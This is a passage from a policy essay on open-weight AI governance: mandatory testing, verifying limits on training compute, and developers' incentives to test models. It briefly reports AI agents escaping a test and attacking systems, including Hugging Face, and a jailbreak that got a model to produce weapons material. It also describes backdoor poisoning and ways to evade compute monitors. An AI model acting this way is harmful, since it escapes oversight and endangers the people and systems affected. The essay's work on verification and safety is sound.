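The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in Kimi K3 or the other releases they allowed. Open models have spread Chinese technology abroad and put pressure on expensive American products. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. DeepSeek, at least, has gone further than the rules require. In December it published a policy of testing its stronger models without guardrails before releasing their weights, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

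### The dispute over mandatory tests

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) of Georgetown University objects to the American exemption for open-weight models. Because of a contractor's mistake, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2, whose weights Meta plans to publish, from tests that version 1.1 had to pass. Anthropic has also called for mandatory tests of both open-weight and closed models.

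Testing modified copies of a model, and using the results to decide whether the developer may publish it, would address the common objection that testing is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distilling it. This is true but a weaker answer, because a closed developer can usually detect some of that and close the account.

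That means somebody must be able to enforce a refusal. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law. Hugging Face could remove a banned model, and the cloud companies could refuse to offer it. He compares this to the way the law makes child pornography and copyright infringement harder to find without eliminating them.

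Banning a model after its release would work well against ordinary use. Few companies would build a product on an illegal model, and losing those users would matter to its developer. A ban would work less well against a determined criminal, who could get a copy from a file-sharing network, as people did with the first LLaMA model. A company renting chips to the criminal might not notice, and a small model can run without a rented server. A government has the most control before the model is first uploaded, if the developer is within its jurisdiction.

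The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, thinks restrictions on open models are currently more dangerous than the models themselves. It values open models for their lower cost and flexibility, and because they make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Cato concludes that policy should not favour one kind of model. As part of its evidence, it cites the attack on Hugging Face, which it wrongly attributes to Claude.

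The concern about liberty is serious because officials who can forbid the release of a dangerous model could also forbid one whose answers they dislike, and calling the ban a safety decision would make it harder to challenge. Court review, which senators have discussed, would help, as would published criteria, which the federal programme reportedly lacks. But Cato's argument is mainly against singling out open models. It has less force against a test that every capable model must take, and it leaves open what should happen when a model fails.

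The White House raises a more practical objection. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Fixed lists of tests do become outdated quickly, as the compute thresholds already have. A law could instead require developers to test against the best attacks known at the time and leave the details to a body such as CAISI.

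Some proposals would reward testing instead of requiring it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting leading companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they agree to regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed an independent risk evaluation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Either plan would give open-weight developers an incentive to run tests they otherwise have little commercial reason to run, but a developer that declined the offer could still release models without testing them.

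### When one country tests and another does not

If the United States required tests and China didn't, blocking an American model that failed but was weaker than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro would protect almost nobody, because attackers could download Kimi instead. If the blocked model were well ahead of every open one, attackers would go without its extra capabilities until a foreign developer caught up. That might take only months, but defenders could use the time to repair software.

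Hedlin fears a worse outcome, in which the United States abandons open weights and users everywhere turn to Chinese models that may be more dangerous. His argument is strongest against a ban, because a test that most American models pass would not drive users to Chinese models in the same way, unless it was so slow or expensive that developers stopped publishing weights.

Developers can also avoid markets with strict rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. This restriction keeps law-abiding European companies from using the models, but the weights are available everywhere else, so an attacker in Europe can easily get a copy.

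MacCarthy proposes requiring all models, including foreign ones, to pass American tests before they can enter the American market, and using that requirement as leverage in talks with China. The threat of exclusion would have some influence on companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish weights partly to win users abroad. But Chinese developers could accept the loss of American customers and keep publishing, and a country testing on its own would then have to examine their models after release.

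## Can limits on AI development be verified if weights are published?

Governments or companies might agree to limit AI development, for example by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, or by slowing down for a year. Each would want evidence that the others were complying, since a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. Inspectors would have to find out how developers used their chips, including any uses they had not disclosed.

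Publishing a model's weights makes some of these checks easier, but it also puts most later limits on that model's use out of reach.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

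By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison. They don't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

OpenAI seems to be the only developer of a well-known open-weight model that has endorsed the statement as a company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI said it hoped to work on the tools with other labs and "the open-source community". But OpenAI mainly sells closed models, as does Anthropic, which also endorsed the statement.

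Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, but Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published his opposition the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was more dangerous. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that Mistral staff also signed, and Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Nvidia staff did. There is no sign that Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba endorsed the statement as a company.

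### Counting chips

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the work a developer declares took place as described and followed the rules, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

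Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Governments register every advanced chip when it leaves the factory and keep track of who owns it.
2. At random moments, each chip saves a fingerprint of the part of the model it is working on.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, check that nobody has tampered with them, and read the fingerprints.
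4. The developer has to produce a training record that accounts for each fingerprint.

A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them to detect the run. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each save a fingerprint every ten days on average. Shavit calculated that inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. If the limit were a third as high, roughly the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, inspectors would need to inspect about three times as many chips.

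Many chips already in use lack the security features this system needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting that can work without them. A data centre logs everything its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run.

For example, 10,000 H100s provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 290,000 of these, the other 10,000 are far too few for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which by Shavit's figures takes at least 115,000. But the same gap every month for a year adds up to 120,000 chip-days, which could be just enough. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps over time.

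They also need a way to check the log. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power use alone would reveal secret training if a government was trying to hide it. Kimpson (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings of the electric current that AI hardware drew. A program trained to recognize permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When run continuously, the program detected all 188 bursts of training mixed in with ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds.

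The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if monitors on 10,000 chips each did the same, inspectors would get over 1,000 false alarms an hour. An operator could cheat at the start by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded what they thought was permitted work. The monitor would then treat training as normal and could miss it.

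Another approach is to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. This could provide good evidence about a known cluster, but none about a hidden one.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as dangerous models come to need fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will fail first. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them, but older ones are harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15%. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search could do better. Knowing who owns a chip may also not show who is using it, since Chinese developers have rented chips in other countries.

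Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could exploit this by spreading one training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of known data centres as ready for use, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes fairly ready, but think developers could probably get round the chip features and sensors until researchers improve them substantially.

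### Checking a training record

Chip accounts reveal how much work a developer did. To find out what it trained, inspectors need a record of the training, and they need to know that the record is true. Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper method:

1. Before training, the developer computes a short code from the full dataset and uses it to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document would change the whole order.
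2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The inspector picks segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, and repeats the training on the declared data.
5. The inspector compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint, allowing for small differences between machines.

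The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspector will pick, or it could falsify only the others. In the procedure *OVIG* (2026) describes, the developer therefore commits to the complete record before anyone draws the sample.

If a fraction q of the segments is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

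With 5% of segments false and 60 checks, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the record has 10,000 segments, the inspector repeats only 0.6% of the training. The method is much less effective when fewer segments are false. If 1% are false, 60 checks will find one only about 45% of the time, and the inspector would need 299 checks to reach 95%. If just one segment in 10,000 is false, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it.

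Small additions matter because around 250 poisoned documents, which could all fit in one segment, can be enough to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect additions this small.

Every segment can be tested with little computation, because a model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. In experiments with a small version of GPT-2, the test exposed invented checkpoints and data that the developer falsely claimed to have trained on. It missed secret extra data, because an inspector can't test for text they don't know about. Repeating the training for that segment did reveal the extra data, even when it made up only 5% of the segment.

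The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so nobody can specify the training data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers rely on reinforcement learning to train models that reason.

More recently, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of its training. They tested this on models with up to 2 billion weights. An inspector can also use their method to check whether a particular text was in the training data, which would help to verify a developer's claim that it had left out papers on dangerous pathogens.

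None of these checks can find a training run that the developer leaves out of the record. Suppose a company trains two models, declares only the smaller one, and hands over an honest record of its training. Every segment in that record is true, so inspectors will find nothing wrong whether they check 60 segments or all 10,000. Shavit notes that companies could voluntarily publish coded versions of their training records, but that this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained other models. Inspectors would have to find the second model through the chip accounts, by noticing work that was missing or didn't match its description.

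Automated AI research, the main worry in *Pacing the Frontier*, would be harder to limit than large training runs. A company could use many small experiments to find better training methods without exceeding a cap on a single run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some aren't ready for use.

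### What published weights make easier

An inspector needs to know that a training record belongs to the model people use. If the weights are public, the inspector can compare the final file in the record with the one on the download page. A closed developer could provide an honest record of one model and serve customers another. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure hardware that could confirm which weights are running, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a government.

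The published file may differ from the last training checkpoint for innocent reasons. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that the main version of Ai2's smallest OLMo 2 model does not match the endpoint of any of three final training runs. Ai2 labels one of those runs an "ingredient", which suggests that the developer combined several runs to make the published model. A complete record would have to include that step.

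Public weights also help inspectors check a hosted service. Suppose an agreement lets companies host only models that have passed certain tests. An inspector could send the same questions to the service and to a downloaded copy of the approved model. Some answers would differ because of hardware or compression, but a consistently stronger model would stand out.

Much less can be learned from the weights about how much computing power went into training. Anyone can count the weights in DeepSeek-V3, but the usual estimate of its training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, and that figure comes from DeepSeek. If the company had trained on three times as many tokens, the file would be the same size, but the training compute would be close to the EU's threshold.

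### What published weights put out of reach

An agreement might require developers to stop using a model until they have dealt with some danger. Scher and Thiergart think a promising way to monitor use is to keep the weights in a guarded data centre and watch what happens there. That is no longer possible once the weights are public because nobody can roll back every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

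Shavit left copied models out of the proposed system. Policing them through hardware would mean monitoring what people do on their personal computers, which Shavit considered ethically unacceptable.

Chip accounts could still reveal very large-scale use. Someone who wanted tens of thousands of copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro to do automated research would need a big data centre, whose operator would have to explain what the chips were doing. A group that ran a few copies would probably go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only work on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else.

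Published weights also give other developers a head start on training. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ operations. A company downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and adds another 5 × 10²⁴. The company has used half of its allowance, but the resulting model has had 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations of training.

The treaty could count the inherited training as well. Publishing the original weights would then help, because an inspector could confirm which weights the company started from. A company that falsely claimed to have started from scratch would have to invent a convincing record of the earlier training, which the checks on starting weights and data order are meant to prevent.

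These checks would miss smaller modifications. The longest fine-tuning attack in O'Brien's study needed only two chips, which a system designed to find thousands would not detect.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors count. It concludes that governments should oversee hardware, because restricting open weights alone would push the problem into places that are harder to govern. This is a good argument for monitoring chips when developers train large new models, but it is less convincing for models that are already public, since people can run or alter many of them on too few chips for anyone to monitor. An agreement to restrict how people use a model would therefore have to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

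### Trials with open developers

Closed developers have good reason to be wary of these inspections, because the method from Choi and colleagues requires them to hand over their data, code and weights. Shavit suggests running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, but Baker and colleagues say such clusters still need to be built.

A fully open developer has already published the material the checks need, so researchers can try them out without exposing trade secrets. Choi and colleagues did this with EleutherAI's Pythia models, which they chose because EleutherAI had published the exact order of the training data.

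No trial seems to have had inspectors check whether an open-weight developer kept to an agreed limit on training, deployment or pace. The closest thing is Gensyn's Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Gensyn, a company, published the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, and a tool for repeating any step.

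Gensyn's main advance is that the repeated step should match the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips use different orders. Inspectors normally have to tolerate these differences, which gives a cheating developer some room to hide small changes. Gensyn's software makes chips use the same order, so a laptop and a data-centre chip produce identical results, though this makes the computation somewhat slower.

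Repeating the whole training run on one ordinary machine would take too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. If they covered every step, they could catch even a single false segment, which a random sample would probably miss. Donaghy and colleagues write that this would prove exactly how they trained the model. It wouldn't prove that Gensyn trained no other models. Gensyn has shown that the method works only for a small model, and Amazon's Ergo has nearly 700 times as many weights.

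Independent researchers have also used Ai2's open records to repeat part of its work. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, they reran a late stage of OLMo 2's training with 12,414 planted copies of documents, using one of Ai2's own runs for comparison. They confirmed that every copy was in its planned position and that 3,700 other randomly chosen positions matched Ai2's data exactly. An inspector could use the same kinds of records to check whether Ai2 had obeyed a limit, although the researchers weren't checking that.

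A realistic trial would also need one team to cheat, by falsifying a few segments or hiding a second training run, and another to try to detect the cheating, much as in the auditing games. An open developer could provide the model and the records. But the trial would not test whether inspectors would keep a closed company's secrets, because an open developer would have none to protect.

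## Should open-weight developers take part in safety verification research?

A developer about to publish one of the strongest open-weight models should test it first and let outsiders check the work. The case for expensive testing is much weaker if people can already download better models, though the developer can still help researchers in other ways.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, makes an open-weight developer's case for safety testing. The American company, which publishes the Inkling models, considers safe open-weight models a public good, but says safety testing must be part of the decision to publish because release is irreversible. It gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling and to fine-tuned copies that complied with harmful requests. From the results, it concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material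 risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in part of this argument. It sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on its own servers, and recommends such services as a stage between an API and open weights. But the point about irreversibility doesn't depend on that interest, and Özcan and colleagues, who work at a think tank, also make it.

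### What a test is worth

A simple calculation shows how much irreversibility matters. The figures are invented for illustration:

- There is a 2% chance that a new model has a serious danger nobody has noticed (p = 0.02).
- If the danger exists, a test has a 70% chance of finding it (d = 0.7).
- The danger would cause $50 million of harm a month (H).
- If the weights are public, the harm lasts 24 months (T).
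- If the model is closed, the developer notices the harm and withdraws the model after two months (m).

Assume that a developer that finds the danger before release either fixes it or cancels the release. The expected harm that the test averts is then:

open release: p × d × H × T = 0.02 × 0.7 × $50m × 24 = $16.8m

closed release: p × d × H × m = 0.02 × 0.7 × $50m × 2 = $1.4m

A $3 million test is worth paying for only before the open release. Nobody knows the true values of p and H, but whatever they are, the test averts twelve times as much harm in the open case because 24 months is twelve times as long as two.

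If the closed developer took more than about 4.3 months to notice the harm, the $3 million test would be worthwhile for it too.

People may use a published model for decades, but T covers only the time when the release adds harm, so it ends when an equivalent model would have appeared anyway. That makes 24 months a high estimate for 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and the newer model was much better at hacking.

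| Release | Months of added harm | Expected harm averted by the test | Worth $3m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no equivalent for two years | 24 | $16.8m | Yes |
| Open, equivalent after three months | 3 | $2.1m | No |
| Closed, withdrawn after two months | 2 | $1.4m | No |
| Open, equivalent already available | 0 | $0 | No |

When an equivalent model is only three months away, the test would pay for itself if the harm exceeded about $71 million a month. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might easily do that much harm, but one that mainly helped people write spam might not.

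False alarms add to the cost of testing. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and each false alarm costs $40 million in delays and lost use. The expected cost is about $2 million, which reduces the net gain from the 24-month open release to $11.8 million. Because dangerous models are rare in this example, nearly four out of five alarms would be false. A developer should therefore follow up an alarm with a better test before canceling a release.

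Waiting for results is also expensive, even when the test finds nothing. If users lose $5 million of benefit for each month of delay, a two-month test costs them $10 million, which is most of the remaining gain. So a fast test that misses a few more dangers could be better than a slow one.

### Who should pay

The developer in this example wouldn't pay $3 million for the test if it bears a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Its private gain would be $1.68 million, although the test is worth $16.8 million to everyone together.

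In their paper on open technical problems, Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, and that researchers risk doing a lot of work for little reward, since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. They call the science of managing these risks a collective good, which usually means that too few people pay for it voluntarily.

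Small teams have the most trouble paying for testing. The Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 startups, warned the American government in July that restrictions on foreign models could weaken startups and give AI giants a monopoly, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. The association was objecting to a ban, but a testing rule could have a similar effect if every developer had to pay the same $3 million, which is trivial for Meta and could be a year's budget for a team of ten.

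Testing should start with cheap tests, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the testing that EU law requires. They would weigh the burden of a test against the developer's size and use expensive tests only when cheaper ones leave doubt.

Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The tester starts with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the code that contains planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model succeeds, the tester can move on to BountyBench, which is closer to a professional's working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym, the most expensive of the three, covers many more flaws and gives statistically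 stronger results.

For open-weight models, the tester would have to remove the model's refusals before running any of these tests, even the one that needs the fewest resources, or the screening could stop too early.

Even with cheap screening, the few models that need further testing still cost the full amount to test. In the example, a grant of just over $1.32 million would make the developer willing to run the $3 million test. Public money is appropriate because the public gets most of the benefit. A larger sum could fund shared tools. If a $10 million toolkit cut the price of each test from $3 million to $1 million, developers would pay for their own tests, and the savings would cover the toolkit's cost after five tests.

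Some of this sharing already happens. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework it used in its fine-tuning study. It has also promised grants for safety research, although they are tied to its own Tinker platform. In the July letter, Nvidia and other companies asked policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Many of the signatories sell chips or computing services to people who run open models, so they could reasonably contribute too.

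At $3 million each, a hundred tests would cost $300 million, a small part of the tens of billions that Hedlin wants the American government to offer developers of safe open models. The Manhattan Institute's plan to reward tested releases with antitrust protection would cost the public little money, but it would not help a startup that has no use for that protection, or Moonshot in Beijing.

Whoever provides the money should also choose the evaluator. If the developer chooses, the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer happy to get the next contract.

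### Can't everyone already test open models?

The July letter argues that open weights let a broad community examine models, find flaws and develop safeguards. By that reasoning, a developer that publishes its weights has already contributed a lot to safety research.

Good evidence supports part of this. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that of the studies it reviewed, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their internals needed access to the weights. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them.

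But these studies begin after a model is released. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with the instructions that constrain its answers. Over about a week, the model produced material on bombs and chemical weapons. Nobody reported checking whether the weapons instructions would work, and Mindgard sells protection against this kind of attack. Still, Moonshot did not reply when Mindgard told it about the findings.

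Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer "safe harbours", which protect researchers from legal action over honest safety tests. Some also put legal or technical obstacles in the way of outside testing.

Outsiders also lack the training data, earlier checkpoints and internal logs, which can leave important scientific questions unanswered. For example, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data worked well in O'Brien's experiment but apparently did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say such results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering. Outsiders can't get those numbers by running more tests on the published weights, but OpenAI could report them in a paragraph.

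Open-weight developers are also needed because much of the existing safety toolkit assumes a closed model. In the conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that current safety frameworks grew out of the challenges of closed models and probably need to change.

The replacements aren't ready. Casper and colleagues list ways to alter a model, such as merging it with another model or compressing it, that researchers have not yet tried as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant training. Academic groups can study these attacks on small models, but only a few companies can train a very large model with and without a safeguard and compare the results. One such comparison might be more useful than many experiments on models with a few billion weights.

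This research might fail. Casper said in his talk that safeguards added after a model has learned something dangerous usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. But a developer that knows its safeguard will fail can make a better decision about whether to publish the model's weights.

### Avoiding cruder restrictions

Casper and colleagues argue that effective safeguards would help preserve the benefits of open models by avoiding a backlash. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, go further and warn that a single case of misuse could end openness.

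Politicians were already considering blunt measures in the summer of 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that American lawmakers proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft of technology. A kill switch makes sense for a closed model, but nobody knows how to build one into published weights so that users can't remove it, so a strict version of the rule could in effect ban open-weight models. Sanctions over theft would not depend on how dangerous a model was.

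Test results would let lawmakers target the models that are dangerous. A developer might reply that lobbying is cheaper than taking part in the research. Tech Policy Press reports that the American government left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews partly because Nvidia and the Little Tech Association campaigned for their exclusion.

That exemption may not survive a serious attack. If one happened, a developer with good records could show what it had tested and why it had thought the release was safe, while a developer that had only lobbied would have much less to show. But other developers would also share the goodwill those records earned, and one careless company could bring restrictions on all of them. The threat of a ban is therefore a better reason for developers to act together than for any one of them to spend millions.

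### Rules written by competitors

Open-weight developers have reason to worry about who would write the standards. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He thinks that many people at closed companies sincerely believe what they say about safety, but that those companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors and stand to gain from the rules they support. The Cato Institute complains that the heads of closed developers call their open competitors inherently risky.

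Anthropic gives the critics some support. Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Dario Amodei wrote in his July post for Anthropic that people should test whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, rather than decide in advance. These positions don't fit together well. If open-weight models are riskier by definition, an open-weight developer has little reason to expect others to judge its results fairly.

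A rule can favour closed companies even if it sounds neutral. For example, if a rule required every developer to monitor its users and be able to withdraw its model, every open-weight model would fail, even one too weak to hurt anybody. A fairer rule would limit the harm a capable attacker could do with a model, whether by fine-tuning open weights or by getting round a closed model's safeguards.

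If open-weight developers refused to take part, closed companies would write the rules alone. Open-weight developers know more than anyone else about how people modify their models, and their own test results would make their case for fairer rules more convincing. Even better, neither side would have the final say. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the American government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and publish as many of the results as possible.

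### Can testing make a dangerous release look respectable?

A developer may run tests mainly to justify a release it has already decided on. Casper and colleagues warn of "safety washing", or making something look safer than it is. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard moves whenever someone releases a stronger model, and that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight.

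That last criticism is fair about OpenAI's decision to publish, which neither SecureBio nor METR could stop. It is too broad when applied to the tests, since SecureBio ran some of them and METR reviewed the methods.

Whether testing helps or hurts depends on what the developer would have done without the test. In the earlier example, publishing without a test creates $24 million of expected harm over 24 months (0.02 × $50m × 24). Testing first reduces this to $7.2 million, which comes from the 30% of dangerous models that the test misses. If the developer was going to publish anyway, the test prevents $16.8 million of expected harm. But if the developer would have kept an untested model private, and publishes only because the model passed, the test adds $7.2 million of expected harm. The release might still be worthwhile if its benefits justify that harm.

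A model that passes may also still be dangerous. If the test never flags harmless models, passing lowers the chance of a hidden danger from 2% to about 0.6%. A company that took a pass as proof of safety and dropped its own precautions could end up worse off than if nobody had tested the model.

The charge is hardest to answer when a bad result wouldn't change anything. The test then averts no harm, costs $3 million and gives the developer a reassuring document to publish. Developers can reduce that suspicion by saying before the test which results would stop the release and letting an outsider report whether they followed through.

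Thinking Machines hasn't gone that far yet. It promises a more detailed framework with "stop conditions", and says that being no more dangerous than existing models doesn't necessarily make a model safe to publish. That is a better standard than the one Özcan and colleagues criticise. But Inkling did well in its tests, so nobody has seen what the company would do with a model that did badly.

Refusing to test would leave the public with less evidence about whether a model is safe. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations, and as Özcan and colleagues say, the public could only take their word that the releases were safe. Critics of OpenAI could at least examine its method and scores.

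### Could the research help attackers?

Published research on a model's weaknesses can also help people who want to exploit them. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation accepts that everyone can see the flaws in open models. According to Cybernews, he told an audience in Lisbon that this visibility also lets people fix the flaws.

Gilbert's answer works well for ordinary software, where researchers can wait for a fix before they publish. It works less well for weights, because an attacker can keep the old file and has no reason to install a version that refuses more. If a researcher publishes a cheap method for restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, that method will work on the old file forever.

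Developers have good reason to do the research before release, while they hold the only copy of the model and can still change it. They also have reason to publish some findings without the details needed to repeat them. If a developer reports that fine-tuning raised a model's biology score from 30% to 60%, a government learns a lot and an attacker learns fairly little. Publishing the training data behind the increase would help an attacker more.

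Secrecy has a limited effect, though, because attackers can already get free tools that remove refusals. Hiding that these tools work would mostly keep honest users from finding out.

### What if other developers don't test?

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer might spend money on tests and cancel a release, and a competitor might then publish an equivalent model anyway.

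The amount of harm the careful developer prevents depends on how soon the competitor publishes. If the competitor publishes on the same day, the developer prevents almost none. If the competitor publishes three months later, the test prevents $2.1 million of harm in the example instead of $16.8 million. Thinking Machines also notes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve.

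The same calculation gives developers a reason to test together. When every developer near the frontier tests its models and holds back the dangerous ones, an equivalent to a withheld model takes longer to appear, so each test prevents more harm. A developer that considers only its own release will miss this benefit, because the value of its test depends partly on what its competitors do.

Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to agree. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten China too. Agreement on cyberattacks looks harder, since governments use them against each other.

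A competitor can undo a developer's decision to hold back a model by releasing a similar one, but the developer's research would still be useful. If Z.ai found a cheaper way to measure what a fine-tuned model can do, Moonshot could use it even if Z.ai never released its own model. A warning to browser makers would also be useful no matter who released the next model.

### Developers well behind the frontier

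Most developers aren't close to publishing the strongest open-weight model. If people can already download something better, T is close to zero, and so is the harm that a $3 million test would avert. Requiring that test would mainly reduce the number of small developers. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

A developer still has to check that its model is behind the frontier in the ways that matter, and general benchmarks may not show this. A model that is mediocre at most things could be unusually good at designing proteins because its developer trained it for that. One that runs on a phone could bring an existing ability to people who can't rent servers. Thinking Machines' Inkling models were behind the frontier, but the company considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, could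 make existing dangers easier to exploit.

Old and simple models can also cause great harm. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that offenders favour open models for making sexual images of children because they can run these models privately. Comparing an image model with the best language models would not reveal this danger. Even a small company that develops an image model should check the training data for abusive material and test whether the model can produce such images.

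Otherwise, a cheap screening test is usually enough before releasing a weaker model, and the developer can help more by opening its records to researchers, as EleutherAI did with Pythia. The records of a small, fairly harmless model are also less useful to an attacker than those of a frontier model.

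## How can open-weight developers take part, and what should they keep back?

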